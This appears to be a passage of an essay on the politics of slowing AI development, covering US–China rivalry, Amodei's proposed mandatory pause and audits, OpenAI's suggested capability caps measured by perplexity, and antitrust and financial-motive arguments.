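Trump refused to slow down AI. He argued that China would quickly catch up, and TechRadar quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. He may be right about China, since its government had not offered to slow down. But as president, he can do more than almost anyone to find out whether the Chinese government would agree to slow down.

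China's government called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said confrontation and malicious competition would serve nobody's interests. The charge is unfair to Amodei's concern about safety, because he also asked American companies, including his own, to slow down. It makes more sense as a reply to the rest of his essay, where he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. An official in Beijing could well read that warning as a proposal to make the American lead permanent.

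Each government's statements make the other's fears look more reasonable, much as in Merton's example of the two countries that expect war. John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too". This describes the eight hesitant companies in the earlier example, but the United States and China may be different, because one or both might race even if they expected the other to stop. The Soviet biologists kept working after the Americans had stopped, although they may not have believed that the Americans had done so.

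### Turning a pause into a rule

Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough and wants Congress to bind every company at or near the frontier. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer account in Chinese, sets out his proposals. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block a dangerous release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A company could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors for about 60 to 90 days.

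Such a wait could slow development considerably. Suppose that each model helps to build the next and that a generation takes six months. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation by the full 90 days, a company would produce four generations in three years instead of six. A foreign competitor with no such rule could still produce six. The law could therefore solve the problem among American companies but not between countries.

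OpenAI's leaders suggested capping how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the cap as safety methods improved. They did not explain what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. They proposed measuring intelligence by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, so outsiders would struggle to compare their scores. Models also gain abilities in later training that has little to do with predicting text. An inspector would therefore learn much less about a model from its perplexity score than the inspectors of 1987 knew about a missile.

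AI companies can't simply agree to slow down, because courts might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Suspicion of the companies' motives is understandable, since each new model costs far more than the last, and UA.News cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, as saying that a slower race would help the laboratories financially. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI in public. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, but his company earns less if laboratories buy fewer chips. There are financial motives on both sides, so they can't settle whether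 a slowdown is needed.

Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test than its decision in November. If it has not met its own security standard and a rival is close behind, another delay would hurt the company, whereas the first six weeks of delay may not have. Outsiders can judge the decision only if Anthropic publishes the standard and lets someone else check whether the company has met it.
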